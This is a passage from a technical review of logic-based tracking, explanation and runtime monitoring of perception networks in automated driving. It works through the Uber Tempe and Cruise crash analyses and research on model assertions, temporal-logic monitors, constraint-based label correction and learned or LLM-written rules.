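| 35 metres | The pulse passed through the expected position | The car isn't there |

The last row is valuable because it gives positive evidence that a place is empty. The first row confirms only that something could be hiding the car, and it would look the same if the car had turned into a driveway behind the bus. A missing return doesn't show whether a place is empty, because a dark surface may reflect too little light to be detected.

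The two sensors' measurements also have to be aligned in time and direction. If a car approaches at 50 km/h and the lidar measurement is a tenth of a second older than the picture, the time gap alone makes the distances differ by 1.4 metres. A rule that compares the distances needs a margin at least that large.

Radar works similarly, using radio waves. These can pass under a vehicle and reflect off the next one, so radar occasionally detects a car hidden from the camera. It gives much less detail about an object's shape, so it may confirm that something is moving behind the bus without showing whether it is a car.

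A second camera helps if it can see past the obstacle, but cameras on the same vehicle are close together. If the edge of the bus is 12 metres away and the hidden car is 20 metres away, moving the camera one metre sideways reveals only about 0.67 metres more of what is behind the bus, since (20 − 12) / 12 ≈ 0.67. A camera on a lamp post or another vehicle can reveal far more, provided the system knows exactly where that camera is.

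### Scoring events against human labels

People can also watch the video and label what happened, and the program's reported events can be scored against those labels. It is reasonable to count a reported event as correct if it has the same type as a labeled event, involves the same two objects in the same order, and differs in time by at most a few frames. Each label can match only one reported event. One can then calculate precision and recall as for a detector, with events in place of objects.

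In the crowd scene described earlier, the program reports four events, at frames 283, 293, 296 and 311. Suppose a person labels these same events at frames 281, 294, 303 and 311, and also labels a fifth event at frame 300 that the program missed. With a margin of five frames, three of the four reported events match, so precision is 75%. Those three are among five labeled events, so recall is 60%. With a margin of ten frames, all four match, so precision is 100% and recall is 80%. A published score therefore needs to come with the margin used.

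An annotator labelling a recording can rewind and see where a hidden car came out, but an online program has to choose an explanation before the car reappears. Some of the program's errors will therefore be reasonable guesses that later frames showed to be wrong. It would be fairer to report two scores, one for what the program concluded at the time and one for what it concludes after seeing the whole recording.

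The labels in KITTI and MOT17, which Suchan and colleagues already use, could partly check the program's explanations. KITTI's labels mark whether an object is fully visible, partly hidden or largely hidden, and MOT17's give the visible share of each person. Neither dataset's labels identify the object in front, though one can often work it out from the boxes. Whenever the program halts a track, one could look up whether the object was really hidden at that frame. If it was fully visible, "missing detections" is the right explanation and `hides_behind` is wrong. The results should give the accuracy for each explanation separately, because if 90% of lost objects are hidden, a program that always answers "hidden" is right 90% of the time.

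Suchan and colleagues have scored their explanations by the resulting tracks, which can be right even when the explanation is wrong. For the scene from *The Bad Sleep Well*, they report that tracking accuracy (MOTA) rose from 58.5% to 100% once the program had explained the gaps. They write that the system can find correct event sequences in such films, but they don't report how many events it got right or wrong.

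Crash investigators label events in far more detail than any tracking data set, but only for a few seconds of driving. The two crashes below did not involve logic programs, and the investigators did not consider such programs, so the analysis of what a rule-based record would have changed is our own.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data and set out what the software made of her:

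| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
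| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them it could not tell that she was moving sideways, and it often predicted that she would stay where she was. Even when she kept one class long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there. It never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

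We estimate from the lane widths that she walked about 9 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 20² / (2 × 7), or 29 metres, to stop, plus some distance for the brakes to build up. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed at least 27 metres to stop and had about 22.

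The software then delayed braking for one second, as its designers intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The designers relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

With a rule-based record, the fault would have been easy to spot. It might have contained entries like these, with times in tenths of a second before impact:

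```
class(o1,other,52).     path(o1,stationary,52).
class(o1,vehicle,42).   path(o1,stationary,42).
class(o1,bicycle,26).   path(o1,stationary,26).
```

At the estimated walking speed, the object was about four metres farther across the road in the third line than in the first, although its predicted path was "stationary" each time. A reader who had the positions could see the contradiction, and a rule could flag it automatically. The justification for each prediction would also include the condition that the object had no usable history. But detecting the contradiction depends on the object keeping the name `o1`. If the tracker gave the pedestrian a new identity each time her classification changed, the record would contain several short-lived objects that each seemed to stand still.

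Suchan and colleagues' program could easily have had the same problem, since writing a tracker's assumptions as rules makes them easier to read but not necessarily correct. A detection can continue a track only if their classes match, so unless the program lists "car" and "bicycle" as compatible, a change from one to the other would halt the track. The new detection would then need its own track, and since new objects may enter only at the border of the picture, the solver might have had to ignore her.

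The record also would not have corrected her class, supplied the missing assumption about people crossing mid-road or allowed emergency braking. Uber had to change the software, which now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and no longer holds back emergency braking. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified her correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

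Uber could make this comparison because it had kept the raw sensor data. The old software's conclusions alone would not have been enough, since nobody could tell from the label "other" that the object was a pedestrian. But the new version contained several changes, so the test doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped for a moment, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. In a filing with a state regulator, Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. With times measured from the taxi's first contact with her, it gives this sequence:

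| Seconds | What the sensors recorded | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the taxi is tracking both | Predicted that neither would enter the taxi's path |
| −0.3 | Last correct classification of the pedestrian | Soon lost track of her |
| −0.25 | Something occupies the space ahead | Braked and steered slightly right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her; the lidar's view includes only her raised leg | Concluded that the impact was on the side |
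| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes | Continued braking to a stop |
| 1.83 | Her legs are visible to the left side camera | Drove off to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts to her resistance | Kept driving |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel is out of step with the others | Diagnosed a fault and began to stop |

The taxi had tracked her for over half a minute before the collision, under the number 138048784. The software used the latest tracked positions to decide where the impact was, but they no longer matched where she was, and it concluded that the impact was on the side. If it had registered a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, it followed the procedure for a side impact, which was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was labelled wrongly on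 the map, so the software looked for a stopping place farther on.

Written as a justification, the decision to drive off might have looked like this:

```
the car pulls over, because
    the impact was on the side, because
        the tracked object is beside the car.
    the car is not yet at a permitted stopping place, because
        the map does not mark this as the outermost lane.
```

Both reasons are false, and a person with the video and a correct map could check them in minutes. If the record also gave the time of the last reliable position, the reader would see that the software had used outdated evidence to locate the impact.

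Before the taxi drove off, data from other sensors already conflicted with the conclusion that the collision was a side impact. The anti-lock brakes reacted 0.23 seconds after the collision, 1.6 seconds before the taxi moved again. If a wheel runs over something just after a collision, there is good reason to suspect that someone is under the car. A program with access to the brake data could have treated this as evidence against a side impact. The side camera also captured the person's legs, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. While the legs were undetected, the logic program would have had no fact about them.

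A safer rule would not have depended on detecting her. Compare two conditions for pulling over:

```
pull_over :- impact(side), not under_car.
pull_over :- impact(side), -under_car.
```

As in the rules for a free lane, the minus sign makes the program wait for evidence that nobody is underneath, so the taxi may block a lane until somebody checks. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends a similar precaution, in which a vehicle that has hit a pedestrian could wait for a remote operator's confirmation before it moves.

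Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But it calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time by braking 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before that contact. This left about 2.1 seconds to react, which is short for a surprised human driver at night but long for a computer already tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid the impact. The software evaluated the Nissan's and the pedestrian's paths separately and did not account for a possible collision between them. A logic program without an event for such a collision would also have failed to account for it.

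People also had trouble with the evidence. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise's staff mostly relied on a 45-second video and did not mention the dragging themselves. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation is part of the same filing by Cruise, found that a poor internet connection in three of these meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly.

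A written account would have reached officials despite a bad connection, but one generated from the software's own conclusions would have misled them. It would have described a side impact, a move to a stopping place and a halt because of a wheel fault, without mentioning the person under the car. Officials would still have needed the side camera's pictures to learn about her.

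## Can rules catch and correct a detector's mistakes?

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept switching the pedestrian's class between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Some of those labels must have been wrong, because an object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle. A rule can detect this kind of mistake from the network's output, without the correct label.

### Assertions about a detector's output

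Programmers often add assertions to their code, which are short checks that raise an alarm when a value makes no sense. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, apply the idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a function that takes a network's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious the suspected error is, with 0 meaning no alarm. They wrote four for vehicle detectors and inspected 50 random alarms from each:

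| Assertion | What raises an alarm | Alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| flicker | An object disappears and soon comes back | 96% |
| appear | An object is there only briefly | 88% |
| multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| agree | The boxes from camera and lidar don't match | 98% |

Each assertion took fewer than 25 lines of code, not counting shared functions. Some of the errors they caught had confidence scores above those of 94% of all boxes, so a cut-off on scores would not have removed them. The percentages cover only the alarms, and Kang and colleagues don't report how many mistakes raised no alarm.

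An assertion can also generate a possible correction. If a car flickers, the program can add a box at the average of its positions in nearby frames, and if an object's class changes, it can substitute the most common one. Kang and colleagues used such corrections as training labels for a detector trained on still photographs. They retrained it on 1,000 frames of a street video, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, and tested it on another day's video. Its average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. Some of that gain may come from training on this particular street.

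### Requirements over time

You have to read an assertion's code to know exactly what it checks. Temporal logics offer a shorter notation with a precise meaning. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, has symbols for the objects in each frame, their classes and their scores, and it can compare one frame with another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also express overlap and area.

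One of their requirements is that an object keeps its class once it has one. In simplified form:

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\;\Box\,\forall b.\;\big(a = b \rightarrow C(a) = C(b)\big)$$

The box $\Box$ means "in this frame and every later one", $\forall$ means "for every object", and $C$ is an object's class. The part $@x$ stores the frame in which the formula selects object $a$, so $C(a)$ is still the class from that frame when $C(b)$ is the class in the later one. The condition $a = b$ means the tracker gave $a$ and $b$ the same identity.

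Hekmatnejad and colleagues print the output of the detector SqueezeDet for a few frames from KITTI. Object 2, a cyclist, looks like this in the first five:

| Frame | Class | Score | Left edge | Right edge | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479 | 690 | 211 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493 | 699 | 206 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511 | 724 | 213 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493 | 705 | 212 |
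| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551 | 658 | 107 |

If we start at frame 0, $C(a)$ is "cyclist". The condition holds in frame 1 and fails in frame 2, so the formula is false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest a less strict requirement, that the class be right in at least four frames out of five. This object has the right class in only three, so it fails this requirement too.

The boxes suggest that the detector made two different mistakes. In frame 2 the box is as wide as before, so the detector apparently found the rider and the bicycle but gave them the wrong class. In frame 4 the box is half as wide and nearly coincides with a "pedestrian" box inside the cyclist's box in frame 3. The detector was probably reporting the rider twice, with and without the bicycle, and in frame 4 it reported only the smaller box. Substituting the most common class would fix frame 2, but in frame 4 it would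 produce a "cyclist" whose box leaves out most of the bicycle.

The requirement also depends on the tracker. If the tracker had given the object a new identity in frame 2, $a = b$ would be false and the monitor would raise no alarm. In Suchan and colleagues' program, a detection can continue a track only if the classes match, so a track could never break this requirement, however often the detector changed the class. A programmer can compare overlapping boxes instead of identities, but then two people who walk past each other may count as one object.

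Checking such rules can be fast. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that runs alongside the detector and takes about half a millisecond per frame for ten objects. They tested it in a driving simulator and reported how long the checks took, but not how many mistakes the checks caught.

One of the two rules is meant to ensure that an object's box overlaps its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As printed, it requires only that the previous frame contain some object $b$ for which "if $a = b$, the boxes overlap" is true. Any object other than $a$ makes this true, because $a = b$ is then false. The printed rule would therefore almost never raise an alarm in traffic.

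### What monitors found in driving data

The clearest result from real driving concerns human-made labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a requirement that if an object suddenly disappears when it isn't near the frame's borders, another object must be hiding it. They applied it to KITTI's labels and found inconsistent uses of "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 video sequences. In one sequence of 390 frames, the monitor found three such frames in less than two seconds.

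Anyone who uses these labels to check a program's explanations should expect some of the labels to be wrong. But some of the alarms may be false, because KITTI has no boxes for walls or hedges. A car behind a hedge would break the requirement even if its label were correct.

*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* uses TQTL to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet without needing true labels. However, a detector that makes the same mistake in every frame would score better than one that is right most of the time.

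Two papers from May 2026 change what the rules apply to. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that turning sensor data into logical statements takes extra networks that are often slow and brittle. They instead apply temporal logic directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. In robot manipulation tasks, the monitor's results closely matched the correct ones. But a person can't tell from two lists of numbers whether an alarm was justified.

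*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) keeps readable requirements and adds a statistical guarantee. Suppose the requirement is that the car has stayed at least 5 metres from every pedestrian for three seconds, and a network estimates from the images that it had 1.2 metres to spare. Comparing earlier estimates with the truth gives a margin that the error rarely exceeds. The monitor can certify the requirement if this margin is 0.8 metres, but not if it is 1.5 metres.

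In a test at a simulated or recorded crossing, the margin matters most for requirements that cover a long period. Estimating the result for the whole period directly gave bounds up to four times tighter than estimating it for each moment and combining the estimates. Setting the margin requires examples with known answers, so this method doesn't work from the output alone.

### Requirements on a single box

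Rules can also check whether the labels on one box fit together. ROAD is a collection of 22 driving videos from Oxford in which each box can have several of 41 labels, for the road user, the action and the location. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added 243 requirements:

| Number | What they require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 214 | Two labels never occur together | A traffic light can't be red and green |
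| 27 | One label needs at least one of several others | Whoever waits to cross is a pedestrian or a cyclist |
| 2 | Some label of a kind is present | Every box has a road user or a traffic light |

Together, the requirements allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues ran six networks on the videos. At every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of each network's predictions broke at least one requirement.

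Many of these violations probably come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. A box with no label above the cut-off breaks exactly two requirements, because it has neither a road-user label nor a location label. Most predictions broke about two. But all six networks also labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

Training can include a penalty for breaking the requirements. For example, suppose a traffic light can't be both red and green. If a network scores a light 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, one version of the penalty is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the green score falls to 0.1, the penalty drops to 0.08. A solver can also enforce the requirements after the network has made its predictions, by looking for the smallest change to the labels that satisfies them all. This correction took about a millisecond.

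The table gives the average precision of three of the networks, out of 100. For the penalties, it shows the best of three formulas.

| Network | Original | Penalty in training | Fewest changes afterwards | Weighted changes afterwards | Penalty and weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.91 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.98 |

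Making as few changes as possible lowered the score of all six networks. If a network gives a light 0.9 for red and 0.55 for green, removing either label counts as one change, so the solver may remove "red". The weighted version avoids this by putting a larger penalty on changing labels that have a clear score and that the network usually gets right.

Training with a penalty helped most networks, but the wrong formula could lower a network's score, as one did for RCGRU, to 29.57. The penalty also didn't significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement. Only changing the output guarantees a reduction. With both methods, the best gains across the six networks were between 0.2 and 1.4 points, so the benefit is mainly consistency with the requirements rather than accuracy.

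Training with logical constraints can also need a lot of memory. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a later method that cut memory use from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB.

### Learning when a network is wrong

People wrote all the rules so far. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review a way to learn rules about a network's errors from data. An engineer supplies possible warning signs, such as a second network's disagreement, and an algorithm selects the ones that predict mistakes. A learned rule might be:

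```
error(X,bus) :- predicted(X,bus), not second_network(X,bus).
```

Suppose the network reports 100 buses and 80 of them are real. The second network disagrees about 20 of the 100, and 14 of those 20 are wrong. Discarding all 20 leaves 80 reports, of which 74 are right, so precision rises from 80% to 92.5%. In general, if a share $p$ of the reports meets the condition, the error rate among them is $e_c$ and the overall error rate is $e$, the change in precision is

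$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(e_c - e) = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\,(0.7 - 0.2) = 0.125$$

The rule improves precision exactly when the network is wrong more often when the rule's condition holds than it is overall. The rule can lower recall but not raise it, because discarding reports never adds a correct detection. If there were 100 real buses, recall would drop from 80% to 74%.

Changing a label is harder than rejecting it. Suppose that of the 20 suspicious "bus" reports, 8 are lorries, 6 are buses and 6 are something else. "Lorry" is the best replacement, but it is right only 40% of the time. If 80 of the network's 100 other lorry reports are right, relabelling these 20 as lorries lowers the precision for lorries from 80% to 73% (88 out of 120). A rule may therefore be good for finding wrong labels but not for choosing the right ones.

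### Combining several networks

If one network's correct reports are lost, another network may still supply them. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, combine detectors in this way without retraining them. Learned error rules first remove suspicious reports. The program then decides, for each network and each class, whether to accept that network's reports of that class. With $H$ for the accepted pairs, it solves

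$$\max_H\ \mathrm{Pred}(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Inc}(H) \le \delta$$

$\mathrm{Pred}(H)$ is the number of labels that objects receive, $\mathrm{Inc}(H)$ measures how often an object receives conflicting labels, and the limit $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. This is abduction, as with the car behind the bus, but the hypotheses are about which networks to trust rather than events in the scene.

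Suppose one network learned from pictures with rain and another from pictures with fog, and they report three objects:

| Object | Rain network | Fog network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle | vehicle |
| 2 | pedestrian | vehicle |
| 3 | nothing | vehicle |

Accepting everything gives four labels, but two of them conflict on object 2. If the limit on conflicts is zero, the program can reject the fog network's vehicle labels, which leaves two labels, or the rain network's pedestrian labels, which leaves three. It keeps the three, which label object 2 a vehicle. If object 2 is really a pedestrian, the program has removed the correct label to keep more labels elsewhere.

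Leiva and colleagues offer two ways to solve the problem. The exact method turns it into an integer program, where each decision is a variable equal to 0 or 1, and a standard solver finds the best combination. The heuristic method goes through the pairs in order. For each pair, it tries several levels of strictness for the error rules and adds the reports that give the most labels without exceeding the limit. It never revises earlier choices. If it starts with the rain network in the example, it accepts the pedestrian and then has to reject the fog network's vehicles, unless stricter error rules remove the conflicting one. Rejecting the vehicles would leave object 3 without a label. If an object still has several labels at the end, both methods keep the one with the highest confidence.

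They tested this on simulated aerial pictures of a city with four classes of object. Each of the six detectors was trained on one kind of weather (clear, rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves), and 15 test sets mixed these conditions. The table gives F1 scores, and the last row is our average of the published figures.

| Test set | Best single network | Majority vote | Heuristic | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
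| One main weather effect | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| One very strong effect | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All effects at once | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| All 15 sets | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The exact method beat the best single network on every set, by an average of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy, relative to that network's scores. The heuristic was much faster but beat the best network on only 8 of the 15 sets. With all weather effects at once, even the exact method performed poorly.

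The best single network is a demanding comparison, because nobody would know in advance which network was best. But Leiva and colleagues seem to have chosen the limit $\delta$ by looking at results on the test sets, which favors their method. They have not tested the method on real pictures or on traffic seen from a car.

The printed integer program counts conflicts without dividing by the number of cases, so any limit below 1 would allow none. This would explain why choosing the label with the highest confidence made no difference to the exact method's results. But the reported results change with the limit, so the code probably differs from the printed version.

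### True scenes that break the rules

British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green. One ROAD-R requirement is that a light can't be both red and amber, so a network that correctly reports both colours violates the requirement, and the correction would delete one of them. Another requirement is that a cyclist can't brake. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every label in the videos satisfied, but this check doesn't reveal mistakes that the labels and the requirements share.

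Rules over time have the same problem. The "appear" assertion flags a child who is visible for a third of a second between two parked vans as a false detection. Balakrishnan and colleagues' other rule requires a confidently detected object in the middle of the picture to have been there in the previous frame, but a person who has just stepped out from behind a van was not. In Kang and colleagues' sample, about one "appear" alarm in eight was wrong. A system that deleted a box at every such alarm would delete some real objects, and they might well be the ones a driver most needs to notice.

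The rules don't flag a consistent mistake. If the detector takes a bus pictured on a billboard for a real one, the bus can still keep its class, move smoothly through the picture and have a location in every frame. A pedestrian whom the detector never finds has no box for a rule to check. Combining networks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, because the program checks only for disagreement.

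A safer design is to flag a suspicious label and keep the original. For an object whose class has just changed, a programmer could write:

```
conflict(T,F)   :- reported(T,F,C), reported(T,F-1,D), C != D.
possible(T,F,C) :- reported(T,F,C).
possible(T,F,D) :- conflict(T,F), reported(T,F-1,D).
```

In frame 2 of the KITTI example, the object could then be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the car can leave room for both. If a light seems to be both red and green, the car can treat it as red. The record still contains what the network reported, so an investigator can see whether the network or the rule was wrong. Corrections are less risky when used as training labels, as Kang and colleagues do, because engineers can test the retrained network before putting it in a car.

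Flagging broken rules would not have supplied the right class in Tempe, since the software never reported a pedestrian, but it could have made the car slow down while the class kept changing. However, if nine predictions in ten break a rule, as with the networks on ROAD-R, a car that slows for every flag would be unbearable. Uber delayed braking because of false alarms, and a monitor that raises too many would give engineers the same reason to ignore it.

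## Where do the rules come from, and how are they checked?

The requirement that a traffic light can't be red and amber at once is wrong for British streets, yet people wrote it and a solver enforced it. If a rule is wrong, explanations that cite it are unreliable. Experts wrote most of the rules described so far, but programs can also learn rules from labelled examples, and researchers have begun using large language models to write them.

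### Rules written by experts

Suchan and colleagues wrote rules that follow objects through driving video by matching detections with tracks and explaining disappearances. Recognising danger takes another layer of rules. They list six safety-critical situations: overtaking, a hidden road user, reduced visibility, a sudden stop, a blocked lane and a person getting out of a parked vehicle. They drew these from a study of everyday driving and from accident research, and don't regard the list as complete.

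Each situation needs a definition in terms of positions and times. For overtaking, a programmer might write:

```
overtakes(A,B) :- behind(A,B,T1), beside(A,B,T2), ahead(A,B,T3),
                  T1 < T2, T2 < T3.
```

This rule covers only a car that completes the manoeuvre. In one of Suchan and colleagues' scenes, car 1 moves into the left lane to overtake car 2. Car 2 then moves left too, to get around a stopped car, and car 1 brakes hard and swerves into the oncoming lane. If car 1 never gets ahead of car 2, the rule doesn't record any overtaking, even though this attempt is far more dangerous than ordinary overtaking. The expert has to decide whether an attempt counts and when it begins.

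Experts also choose the starting assumptions. In Suchan and colleagues' program, every new track begins as fully visible. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is only partly visible at first, so the program needs a further event to correct the assumption.

Traffic law looks like a ready-made source of rules. German law, for example, requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town. In ASP, this could be:

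```
too_close(A,C) :- overtakes(A,C), cyclist(C), in_town,
                  gap_cm(A,C,G), G < 150.
```

The required distance is the easiest part of the rule to write. The detector's boxes are in pixels, so another sensor or a calculation has to supply the gap in centimetres, and a map has to supply `in_town`. The result also depends on how the rule defines overtaking. If a driver passes too close to a cyclist's back wheel but gives up before completing the pass, the program finds no violation.

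Other duties, such as driving at a speed that suits the conditions, specify no number. Duties can also conflict, as when a driver can get around a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line. A programmer can rank the duties with weak constraints, but somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise each violation.

Suchan and colleagues give regulation as a reason for using readable rules, citing 20 propositions on automated driving from the German transport ministry. However, they include no traffic law in the rules they print, and they leave "situational norms" to later work.

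### Rules learned from examples

*Inductive logic programming* searches for rules that fit labelled examples. With background knowledge $B$, it looks for a set of rules $H$ such that

$$B \wedge H \models e \ \text{ for each positive example } e, \qquad B \wedge H \not\models e \ \text{ for each negative one}$$

With real data, the learner usually has to accept some errors. The formula for induction resembles the one for abduction, but abduction takes the rules as given and looks for what happened in one scene, while induction looks for rules that hold across many scenes.

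*XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a white paper from the company Brainyblaze Dynamics, reports a test of this on CAVIAR, a collection of surveillance videos. The learner had to find out when two people are "meeting". It had labels for what each person was doing, but it also needed to know whether the two were close together. In one version, the distance threshold was set by hand. In the other, a small network received the two people's coordinates and had to learn what "close" means. The network had no distance labels and learned only from how well the rules that used it predicted meetings.

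Dubrovin and colleagues divided the data into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third. In every round and with both versions of "close", the learner found the same two clauses:

```
meeting(P,T) :- both_inactive(P,T), close(P,T).
meeting(P,T) :- both_active(P,T),   close(P,T).
```

Here `P` is a pair of people, and "active" means moving on the spot, so the rule excludes people who are walking. The F1 scores were:

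| Part used for testing | Hand-set distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Third | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The learned version did as well as the hand-set one without anyone choosing a threshold. Its higher mean comes entirely from the second part and is therefore weak evidence that learning the distance is better.

Dubrovin and colleagues also report several failures. In a harder version of the task, the learner had to find event-calculus rules for what starts a meeting and what ends it. To guard against rules that fit by chance, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and required a rule to beat nearly all the scores from the shuffled labels. With the hand-set distance, F1 was 0.73 over ten rounds. The learner found no rule for the end of a meeting in any round, so once a meeting started, it continued until the pair was no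 longer visible together.

Adding two relations about people moving apart raised F1 to 0.78. Dubrovin and colleagues still treat 0.73 as their main result, because they chose the new relations after seeing the first errors on the same data.

With the learned distance, F1 in this harder version fell to 0.001. Recall was 0.0005, or about one of the 1,833 frames with a meeting. The network had learned something about distance, since in the one round that kept a rule using it, every pair it counted as close was close, though it found only 27% of such pairs. But the search kept a rule only if it explained enough new starts of meetings, and each round had only a handful of these. The network missed a few, so the search rejected the rule in nine of the ten rounds.

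In the version of the data that researchers usually use, two of the source videos appear in both the training and the test file, and one video alone contributes 855 duplicated frames. When Dubrovin and colleagues removed the duplicates and made sure that no scene was in both training and test data, F1 for meetings fell to zero, even with the hand-set distance. In nine of ten rounds, the clause produced for the simpler version of the task was "both inactive and close", which gave 106 false alarms and no correct frames on the test scenes.

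One group of related scenes contains 1,323 of the 1,812 remaining meeting frames (73%), and the clause is true only of meetings in that group. The clause reads like a sensible definition of a meeting, and the learner had found it repeatedly, but neither fact shows that a rule will work in a new place if the training and test data come from the same scenes. For driving, testing this means keeping whole streets out of the training data.

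A learner also can't find a rule that its vocabulary can't express. Dubrovin and colleagues show this with ship movements off Brest. The labels came from a hand-written rule that two vessels have a rendezvous if they are close together in open water, stopped or slow, for at least 240 seconds, and neither is a tug or a pilot boat. The learner's eleven relations didn't include duration or vessel type. The best wording of the remaining conditions finds every rendezvous, but only 49% of its detections are correct. Its F1 is 0.66, close to the learner's 0.67.

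With an added relation for the duration, F1 rose to 0.997. But a live system couldn't use that relation in time, because nobody can know at the start of a slow approach whether it will last four minutes. A car that has to recognise overtaking before it is complete would have the same problem.

### Rules written by language models

A language model needs far fewer examples, because it has already learned from a great deal of text and code. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) took complete ASP programs for answering questions about pictures, removed every rule that mentioned one operation, such as counting, and asked a language model to restore that operation. They used three data sets: CLEVR (simple shapes), GQA (real photographs) and CLEGR-V (transit maps).

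For each example that the damaged program answers wrongly, the procedure is:

1. The language model receives the remaining rules, the facts about the picture, the question and the correct answer.
2. It proposes several sets of rules, in response to three differently worded requests.
3. The solver runs each proposal. If there is a syntax error, the model gets the error message and one chance to correct it.
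4. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the wrong and the right answer and can revise the rules.
5. The solver runs the program on all the examples that earlier rules had to solve. The new rules stay only if every answer is still correct.

Each attempt used at most ten examples and often fewer than five. The table shows the average share of correct answers after the repair:

| Language model | GQA | CLEVR | CLEGR-V |
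|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9% | 100% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 88.5% | 94.1% | 86.8% |

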